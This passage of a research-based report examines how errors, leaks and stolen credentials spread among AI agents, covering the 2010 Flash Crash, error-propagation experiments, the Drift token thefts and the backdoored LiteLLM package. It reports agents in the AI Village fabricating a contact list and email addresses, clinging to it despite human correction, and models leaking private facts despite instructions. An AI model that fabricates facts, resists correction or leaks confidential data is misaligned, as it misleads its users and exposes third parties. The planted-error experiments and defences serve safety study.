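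Perrow argues that more safeguards may not help, because they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

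However, Dulac and colleagues reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that the only remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backups and protective devices, and that engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a controller's mistake. Dulac and colleagues add that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

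### Limits for AI agents

The simplest way to loosen the links between agents is to use fewer agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider whether a fixed sequence of steps could do the job before using autonomous agents. A company that needs agents can limit them in several ways, each of which blocks a different path by which a fault can spread.

Narrow permissions give each agent access only to what its work requires. If the hypothetical retailer's support agent had its own key that opened only customer records, leaking the key would expose those records but would not let a thief send refunds directly. One compromised agent would no longer give an attacker direct access to every system the company owns. The attacker might still reach those systems through other agents, because an agent without permission to make a payment can ask one that has it. Reid and colleagues call this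 the "confused deputy" problem.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. If the retailer issued a new key for each task and set it to expire after ten minutes, the key in the support agent's email would probably have expired by the time anyone found it. Expiry protects less against a thief who can read each new key as it arrives. The company may also need to withdraw access before a key expires. Reid and colleagues point out that a change of permissions during a long task must interrupt the agents, which won't happen if the software checks permissions only at the start.

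Giving an agent separate memory for each task stops a fault in one task from spreading to others through what the agent remembers. Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh context (the text the model works from) for each task and each person the agent serves. The support agent then can't repeat one customer's address to another, and a false statement in one conversation doesn't affect the next. Instructions to keep information private are less dependable. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Mireshghallah and others in which models summarising meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. The company also has to divide up shared folders, because a fault can spread through shared files, as the false contact list did in the AI Village.

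Gradual release limits how many customers a bad update can reach. The retailer could apply its new price file to 1% of products, watch the sales for an hour, and continue only if they looked normal. When the average charge for those products rose a hundredfold, software would automatically restore the old file. A few customers would still have paid $2,000 for a kettle, and restoring the file wouldn't refund them. The method also misses faults that don't appear early, such as Microsoft's dormant fault of November 2026.

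A rate limit caps how often an agent can do something, or how much it can spend, in a given period. It would stop the support agent's retries from overloading the payment system. It also puts a ceiling on the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed:

maximum loss = cap per hour × hours until someone stops it

If the billing agent can refund at most $1,000 an hour, forged refunds can cost the retailer no more than $24,000 in a day, or $168,000 in a week. The actual loss would be smaller because genuine refunds use up part of the cap. Halving the time between audits reduces the worst case as much as halving the cap, so a cap works well alongside human review.

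Financial exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which halt trading instead of slowing it. In 2010, one interrupted a cascade between trading programs.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

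The cascade began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

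Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began reselling, which increased the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Another blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), identifies this loop as the origin of the crash. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing many of them back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The high volume made the market look busy when it had almost run out of buyers. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $58 million.

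At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange designed this rule to prevent a chain of automatic orders from pushing the price outside a preset range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, or a little over half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it did at the start of each trading day.

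Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose rapidly. The pause therefore seems to have broken the loop between the programs without anyone removing the original cause. The main evidence is the timing, since the price had dropped 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause and stopped falling right after it. The SEC and CFTC staff also found that pressure to sell eased and interest in buying increased during the five-second pause. However, buyers might have returned at those low prices even without the pause.

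The staff concluded that the large automated sale set off the crash at a time when traders were already nervous about European debt and buyers were scarce. The responses of other trading programs then made it worse. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summarised the findings as "there was no one culprit".

This account drew wide criticism, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested it (Fortune, 2016). A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted placing large sell orders that day that he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these made up 20–29% of all sell orders on offer and contributed to the imbalance. He cancelled them about five minutes before the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell,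 which suggests that their programs were working much as usual.

The argument over blame makes little difference to the case for circuit breakers, because the exchange's rule depended only on price and would have triggered whichever explanation was right.

### When halts and limits do harm

The same afternoon provides good evidence against automatic halts. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares used systems that paused trading when prices moved too far. At about 2:45, many of these systems paused at once. Staff then assessed the risks, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they left the rest of the market without the buyers it needed.

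For some shares, the only offers left were token offers that dealers post at absurd prices to meet a formal obligation. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at least 60% above or below the shares' starting prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

Halts can also conflict with one another. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that automatic slowdowns on the New York Stock Exchange made the crash worse because no other exchange used them. Afterwards, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a rule that would pause trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price changed by 10% within five minutes.

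A company with several agents needs similar coordination. Reid and colleagues warn of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. If the retailer halted only its billing agent, the support agent might keep promising refunds that nobody would pay.

People also have to set each limit before they know what fault it will have to contain. The market-wide circuit breakers in place on 6 May 2010 did not trip, and regulators later considered changing their thresholds. But a limit that is too tight stops sound work on a busy day, and staff may then switch it off.

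Blocking only the extreme actions can reduce this harm. SEC staff were considering a rule that would prevent trades outside a set price range but let trading continue within it. The retailer could refuse to charge for any product whose price had risen more than tenfold overnight, and keep paying refunds.

Perrow's warning about complexity applies more to automatic reversal and circuit breakers than to narrow permissions and separate memory. The first two add mechanisms that can misfire or, like the trading firms' pauses, interact in ways nobody intended. Narrow permissions and separate memory mainly remove links between agents, although they leave the company with more keys and folders to manage.

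All of these methods sacrifice some speed or convenience. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people often choose tightly coupled designs because they are more efficient and can do more. Gradual release delays good updates as well as bad ones. An agent with no memory of last week has to ask the customer to explain the problem again.

Isolation can also keep useful information from spreading. Perrow observed that "loose coupling muffles warnings". About a year and a half before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wrongly cut back the emergency water, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. An engineer at the company that built both reactors proposed warning other plants, but his memo stalled inside the company until after the second accident. Similarly, a customer might report a wrong price to an isolated support agent that has no way to pass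 the report on.

### Giving people time to review

Five seconds is long enough for a person to notice that trading has stopped, but hardly long enough to find out why. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee advising the regulators thought the 2010 pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. Some of the exchange's pauses are now longer. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause if the price of a contract based on the S&P 500 moves more than 3.5% within an hour outside US trading hours.

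A halt helps a reviewer much more if new work stops arriving too. The trading firms had designed their own pauses to let people assess the market before restarting. Staff had to judge whether prices were real or caused by faulty data, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. Most shares were back at normal prices by about 3:00, once people had had time to check their data and systems. But some firms had switched to manual trading while the market was still moving, and their staff could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

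The retailer can halt charges for longer than a stock market can halt trading, because most customers will wait an hour for a kettle. Suppose a circuit breaker stops all charges when the average charge reaches ten times the previous day's. The charges wait in a queue. None goes through, but people can change or cancel them, as in the exchange's pause. The software alerts a manager and shows the queue, the limit that triggered the halt and the most recent changes to the system, including the new price file. Because the charges are on hold, the manager can review them without having to act faster than the agents.

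This works only for faults that noticeably change a figure the company measures, which a few forged $35 refunds would not. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers the alert. For payments, staying halted is usually safer. After correcting the price file, the manager can have the billing agent process a few orders and check those charges before releasing the rest.

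## Do errors grow as AI agents pass them on?

Caps, halts and human review all matter less if most errors die out on their own. That depends on how readily agents pick up errors from one another and how soon they drop them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes both tendencies with a mathematical model similar to those for the spread of a disease.

### When one error becomes many

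The model follows a single false statement, such as "the price file is in dollars", through several rounds. In each round, every agent reads the output of certain other agents and then writes its own. An agent has adopted the error if its output asserts the false statement or depends on it, but not if it mentions the statement only to reject it.

Three quantities decide what happens:

- β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the error in one round after reading one other agent that holds it.
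- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in one round, for instance after checking a reliable source.
- ρ(A) measures how densely the agents read one another. A is a grid with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ(A) is simply that number.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the error now. Its probability in the next round is

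next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

The first term covers an agent that already held the error and keeps it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold the error and picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads. The product over those agents, labelled j, is the chance that the agent picks up the error from none of them.

At the start almost nobody holds the error, so every s is tiny. That makes 1 − sᵢ very close to 1. The square bracket comes close to β times the sum of the sⱼ, because an agent will hardly ever pick up the error from two others at once. What remains is

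next s ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s

Here s lists the probabilities for all the agents, and I is the grid that leaves such a list unchanged. Applying this step again and again multiplies the error's reach by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) each round. The error grows if that factor is above 1, which is the same as saying

βρ(A) > δ

An error spreads if agents pick it up faster than they drop it. The ratio βρ(A)/δ is roughly the number of new adoptions that one holder causes before dropping the error, like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Growth slows when few agents are left to adopt the error.

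Xie and colleagues offer the ratio as a rough guide and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction of risk. The model keeps β and δ the same for every agent and every round. It also treats each exposure as independent, which is doubtful because an agent that has just rejected a claim from one source will probably reject it from the next.

### What a reviewer would have to catch

As a hypothetical example, suppose five agents all read one another, so ρ(A) = 4, and suppose β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The growth factor is 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35, so the error's reach initially grows by about 35% a round. Each holder causes about eight new adoptions before dropping the error.

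One way to review this system is to go through what the agents already hold, such as their notes, files and unfinished work, and clear out the errors. Assume that the agents read one another before the reviewer gets there, so errors adopted during a round survive until the next one. If the reviewer catches a share c of the errors already held, the growth factor becomes

0.95 × (1 − c) + 0.4

This falls below 1 once c is above about 37%. If the reviewer could also clear the errors adopted in the same round, 26% would be enough.

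A reviewer could instead screen the messages between agents and block a share m of the faulty ones. The growth factor is then

0.95 + 0.4 × (1 − m)

Now the reviewer has to catch more than 87.5% of errors. Screening doesn't remove errors that agents already hold, and the agents drop only 5% of those each round, so the reviewer has to keep new adoptions below that 5%.

Clearing errors that agents already hold is sometimes no easier than screening the messages between them. For a network in which all five agents read one another, Xie and colleagues fitted a rate of β = 0.37 for passing an error to each reader and δ = 0.025 for dropping it. At those rates, each agent holding the error would pass it to about 1.5 others in a single round. A reviewer who cleared every held error once a round would still be too late to stop the spread, and one who screened messages would have to block more than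 98% of the faulty ones. If agents never dropped errors by themselves, screening that missed even a few faulty messages would slow the spread but not stop it.

### What spread in the experiments

To get those fitted values, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five agents, let the agents exchange messages for five rounds, and counted how many repeated it. They ran 20 trials for each network shape. The values in the ρ(A) column below depend only on the network shape.

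| Network shape | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator linked both ways to four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some random links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | Depends on the links | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The growth condition predicts no growth in the one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero because nothing an agent writes ever comes back to it. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition identifies loops in which agents keep exposing one another to the same error, but it misses errors that pass once down a line and corrupt everything along the way. The hypothetical retailer's wrong kettle price spreads this way, from the price file to the billing agent, the sales report and the stock order. The number of programs with a wrong figure rises by only one at each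 step, but the cost can rise much faster.

The tiny values of δ are less alarming than they look. A codeword isn't false, so the agents had no reason to drop it. The test measured how readily agents repeat text, which only partly determines how they would treat a mistake.

A more realistic test used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the starting instructions of one agent in each of six teams, built with popular multi-agent software. In five teams every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth about 89% did. This happened even in teams with an agent assigned to review the others' work. However, agents are built to follow their instructions, and these agents may have had nothing to check the notice against.

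When the researchers inserted a false claim into ordinary messages without trying to make it look legitimate, it almost never affected the final result, except in one combination of software and task, where it did so 47% of the time. Versions that looked more legitimate misled the agents in most cases. How far an error spreads seems to depend heavily on how believable it is. Accidental errors may therefore spread easily, because language models tend to make mistakes that sound right.

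### Errors that shrink

An error that only one agent receives may do little damage. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran teams of agents on the same questions with and without an added error. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the researchers organised the agents in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a vote. The accuracy of the final answers fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when a single agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it.

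The likely reason is that when one agent has a wrong fact, the others still have the right one to check it against. They lose that protection when the error is in a source they all share. The retailer should therefore worry more about errors in its shared price file than about a wrong price in one agent's message.

Some of these teams performed poorly even without an added error. One was 38% accurate, and its accuracy fell to 8% when all its agents received the error. Teams like this had limited accuracy to lose, but that applies equally to both conditions and doesn't explain the large difference between them.

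These small losses are consistent with the near-total spread of the outdated notice, because a team can pass an error around and still reach the right answer. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that relied on the error, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers.

Agents sometimes correct errors as well as outvote them. For *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored them from 0 to 1, where 0 meant that reference facts fully supported them. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

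They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a sound claim | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed | 1.6% |

The agents corrected errors almost five times as often as they made them worse. However, answer accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three agents, because they also lost or damaged some sound claims. A single agent with reference documents had an accuracy of 0.815, though it made more unsupported claims than the chain. Looking facts up seems to get more of them right than asking another agent to revise the answer.

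The order of the models probably makes the amount of correction look larger than it was. The average score for first answers is identical to the overall average for OpenAI's GPT-5.3, and the average for third answers is identical to the one for Meta's Llama 3. It therefore seems that GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main runs and Llama 3, which had the best score of the three models, always answered third. Part of the improvement may just be the difference between those two models. But some of it looks real, because when Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, GPT-5.3's score improved from about 0.42 when it answered first to about 0.33 when it answered last.

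A third experiment also found modestly fewer errors at the end of the chain than at the start. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to three agents in sequence. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw the proposal and worked through the question, and a critic could change the result. Across eight combinations of models, the planner was wrong in about 900 of roughly 5,400 cases. The published accuracy figures imply about 690 wrong final answers, a net reduction of nearly a quarter.

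Reid and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. That is fair, since more than three-quarters of those errors remained, but the errors did not grow. Every model, whether executor or critic, corrected wrong answers more often than it made right ones wrong, though sometimes only slightly. As a critic, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 changed 3.0% of answers from wrong to right and 1.9% from right to wrong.

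All three models in Barrak's experiment are well behind the current best. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions, where errors are easier to correct than in most office work because the right answer is always one of the options.

### How the agents are organised

Barrak also tested simpler chains, in which agents had no set roles and each passed its answer to the next. Some of these chains turned right answers into wrong ones. On programming questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time alone. With Gemini in the first two positions and the weaker GPT-4o giving the final answer, accuracy fell to 72%, close to GPT-4o's accuracy alone. Clear roles and a fixed format for each handoff raised it to 98%.

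*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the Kim study of shared mistakes, reports much larger effects. It compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design. It reports that errors grow 17.2 times in teams whose members work separately, but only 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator that checks the work.

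These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the agents' records. The share of tasks that ended in failure was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent. The 17.2 figure is also weak evidence about errors spreading between agents, because the agents in that design never read one another's work. A final step joined their answers without comparing them, so any mistakes stayed in the result.

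The task made a bigger difference. On financial research, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents. Several agents could search for different information at once, and the coordinator put it together. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, compared with between 17% and 35% for the teams. One of these tasks needed only three moves, which one agent in a team made, while two others did the unnecessary work of looking up the recipe and checking the materials.

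A coordinator can catch other agents' errors, but it can also spread its own widely. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the coordinator, the error reached every agent in both systems they tested. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other. If the retailer put one agent in charge of the rest, that agent's output would be the most useful to review.

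### Errors that agents hold on to

Agents in the AI Village kept believing in a contact list that o3 had invented, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. According to Reid and colleagues, the belief spread between agents without messages, through the shared file system, where Claude Sonnet had created an empty file for the list. Claude Opus even tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox. Reid and colleagues attribute the agents' resistance to correction to their persistent memory and the stored file.

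In the growth model, δ was close to zero, because an agent that accepted the correction could pick the error up again the next time it opened the folder. Screening messages would have helped little, since the error spread mostly through the file. To end the search, a reviewer would have had to delete the file and correct the agents' memories, or someone would have had to stop the work, as eventually happened.

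A record of where each file came from would have helped by showing that Claude Sonnet had made the file itself and had not found a list. Separate memory for each task might also have limited the damage. The people running the experiment later banned o3 after it spent months spreading made-up information.

We can't tell from one case how often agents cling to an error like this. Reid and colleagues note that existing tests measure how easily agents switch to a wrong answer, but not how firmly they hold it afterwards. So δ is the least well-measured part of the growth condition, even though it determines whether a reviewer can rely on errors fading.

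Some errors also stop spreading without being corrected. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post on the experiment's own blog, describes two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

### Blocking errors and finding their source

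Xie and colleagues built a defence that checks messages on their way from one agent to another. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that match go through, and claims that contradict the record go back to the sender for rewriting. What happens to the rest depends on the setting:

- The fast setting passes them on with a label that marks them as uncertain.
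- The balanced setting checks only those from influential agents, such as a coordinator.
- The strict setting checks all of them, using a store of reference facts and an AI model as judge.

They tested the defence against deliberately planted errors and compared it with simply asking each agent to review its own output before sending it.

| Method | Final results free of the planted error | Usable results free of the error | Text processed per usable result (tokens) |
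|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The strict setting processed nearly twice as much text as the balanced one but kept the error out of only one more result in a hundred. This supports checking the most influential agents first.

Some results were weaker than the averages. In one system, the fast setting kept out only 58% of one kind of planted error. The researchers also built the store of reference facts themselves, and a company would need an equally reliable one for its own business. The retailer could compare prices with last month's, but it may have no record that shows whether a customer's refund request is honest.

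Two other automated defences kept the error out of more than three-quarters of final results, but they also stopped much of the useful work, so fewer than one result in six was both usable and free of the error.

Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that holds back or returns faulty claims, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence, even though the software still examined every message. A person who receives alerts but can't hold a message back would probably do no better.

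Even the full defence mostly slowed the spread of errors rather than stopping it. In a team with a coordinator, the fast setting cut β, the rate at which errors spread, from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents reached fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ, the rate at which agents drop errors, also fell to zero, perhaps because there were few errors left to drop, so βρ(A) was still larger than δ. In the model, the error's early growth fell from about 65% a round to about 12%, so the time it took to double its reach rose from under two rounds to around six. That may be enough for a short job, but a system that runs for weeks also needs a way to remove the errors that get through.

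Removing errors permanently requires finding where they started. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent. Choosing the agent whose output had changed the most was right only 43% of the time, because the outputs of later agents often change more than that of the agent at fault. When the researchers first estimated how much of each agent's change came from the agents before it, they found the right agent 77% of the time and cut the false alarm rate from 23% to 5%.

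Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responds to errors in what it reads, then combined those measurements along the links between agents to predict which arrangements an error would harm most. Their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match, but they predicted the size of the effect less accurately. In a related test, they used the measurements to choose one agent and restored its original instructions, which raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of the undamaged system.

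A person investigating the retailer's failure could easily start with the stock program, because the most striking change would be its order for a hundred times too many kettles. But the stock program would be working correctly.

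## How leaked data and weak encryption spread

Unlike a wrong price, which a company can correct, leaked private information can't be taken back once someone has read it, so its δ in the growth model is zero. A company can cancel a leaked credential, which makes every copy useless. Until it does, the credential may open a system that holds more credentials, each of which opens something else.

### Private information in the wrong place

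Researchers often judge privacy leaks by Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It holds that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to an insurer's marketing department.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied this standard to meeting summaries, using 20 generated transcripts. In each, three colleagues discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the fourth must not find out. They also mention something everybody needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth then joins the meeting, and afterwards a model writes a summary for everyone who attended. Despite instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%.

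Those are averages over ten attempts at each transcript. GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the transcripts. The researchers counted only exact matches, so they would have missed a reworded secret. One older model leaked 9% of the time, but it left out the information everybody needed in 64% of its summaries.

GPT-4 seems to have recognized the rule but not followed it reliably. In a related test, one character tells another a secret, and the second character later has a reason to share it with a third. When asked directly whether sharing it would be acceptable, GPT-4 answered wrongly only 6% of the time. When it had to write what the second character should say, it revealed the secret at least once in 22% of the stories.

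Both models are now far out of date, but current ones still leak. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shared by a whole team in 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient. It labelled every fact by whether the task required it and by which colleagues could see it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. Every task had a correct solution that revealed nothing private.

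The researchers compared a single agent serving the whole team with teams in which each person had a separate agent. All the agents had strong privacy instructions. The results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were:

| Model and arrangement | Unsuitable facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague | Needed facts gathered | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
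| Fable 5.1, one shared agent | 40.3% | All, by definition | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Fable 5.1, separate agents with a coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Fable 5.1, separate agents in direct contact | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one shared agent | 19.3% | All, by definition | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, separate agents with a coordinator | 15.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% | 33.7% |
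| GPT-6 Astra, separate agents in direct contact | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |

Separate agents leaked less, largely because they shared less of everything, including information the task required. The strict scoring counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs, even if only in the notes an agent gathered before making its decision. Some labels are also debatable, since human annotators agreed with only 80.6% of the labels for who could see what. The leak rates are still high, given that none of the tasks required a leak.

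Adding memory moved leaks from the agents' messages to the memory they shared. When Gupta and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol a mixture of private and shared memory, unsuitable facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strongest privacy instructions. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague rose from 15–28%, depending on the instructions, to 36–50%. The agents sent fewer messages because they could look things up in the shared memory, but every other user's agent could also read it.

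GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, leaked only 0.2% of facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to something useful and 42.9% of facts that merely looked relevant. An agent like the hypothetical retailer's would probably keep a customer's divorce out of a delivery note unless it explained the change of address.

An automated filter that checked the single agent's output cut leaks from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts that got through fell from 97.0% to 77.9%.

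A person can easily catch some of these leaks. In an example from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asks GPT-5.4 for a quick update based on a to-do list and tells it to include someone called Claire. The update lists sprint notes, coffee pods and a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. The user would notice the problem at a glance if they read the update before sharing it. When one agent writes a fact into shared memory and another later reads it, nobody has the same opportunity to catch the leak.

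### The theft of the Drift tokens

A failure at one company can spread to hundreds of others through credentials. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other software, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* and a report by Google's security researchers, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe the chain:

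1. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and searched for credentials.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.
3. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts.
4. The intruder searched the copied records for passwords and keys to still more systems.

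The thefts affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. The chatbot mattered because it gave one supplier access to so many companies' data. No step in the published chain of events depends on a mistake by the chatbot's language model.

One of those companies was Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. According to Cloudflare (2025), the intruder first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and studying how its support team worked. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the copying job to hide the evidence.

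Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into those support cases, much as the retailer's support agent pasted a log into its email. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found that a single stolen credential had exposed 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue, but did not say how. The announcement came about five months after the intrusion began and two days after the last known theft from Salesforce. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens the same day, which stopped their further use but could not recover the stolen data.

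The warning then took days to reach the victims. Cloudflare did not connect the announcement with its own systems until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. Validity's *Security Incident Notification* (2025) reports that Salesforce told Validity on 29 August. Elastic, another Drift customer, received no notice but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

The first advice was also too narrow. Salesloft initially told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the issue did not affect them. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services whose tokens the intruder had taken. A reviewer who followed the first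 notice would have left some of these connections open.

Salesloft later told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, and that they should treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspicious. Its list of malicious addresses includes both addresses the intruder used against Cloudflare. An automatic rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own addresses would probably have stopped those logins without a human reviewer.

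The chain began in Salesloft's GitHub account, which no customer could have reviewed. Reid and colleagues warn that as agents increasingly work across company boundaries, some failures will arise that "no single organisation's controls can reach". Their warning is about failures in the interaction between agents, but the Drift thefts show that the same limit applies to much simpler technology.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

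The second chain began with Trivy, a free program that companies use to scan software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP misused an automated account belonging to the project to publish a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

LiteLLM is a free package that lets programs use models from many AI companies. Its developers ran the security scanner Trivy automatically in their build and release process. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers used the scanner to obtain the maintainer's credentials for PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. On 24 March they used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

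Programs download LiteLLM more than three million times a day, often because another package requires it. The malicious versions searched for over 50 categories of secrets, including cloud credentials, according to Trend Micro, so any machine that installed them could become the starting point for the next attack in the chain. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were downloaded more than 40,000 times.

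Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch noticed the poisoned LiteLLM package because his laptop became almost unusable. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, he describes the laptop as "stuttering hard", which a machine with 48 gigabytes of memory shouldn't do. His AI programming editor, Cursor, had started a tool that automatically downloaded LiteLLM. The malicious code in the package had a bug that made it repeatedly start new copies of itself.

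According to FutureSearch's timeline, the attackers uploaded one of the two malicious versions at 10:52 UTC, McMahon's laptop downloaded it at 10:58, and he forced a restart at 11:09, with about 11,000 processes running. He investigated the freeze with Claude Code and found that this version had no matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page. He then reported it to PyPI, which withdrew the package. Snyk estimates that the two versions were available for about three hours, while SOCRadar, another security company, refers to a 40-minute window.

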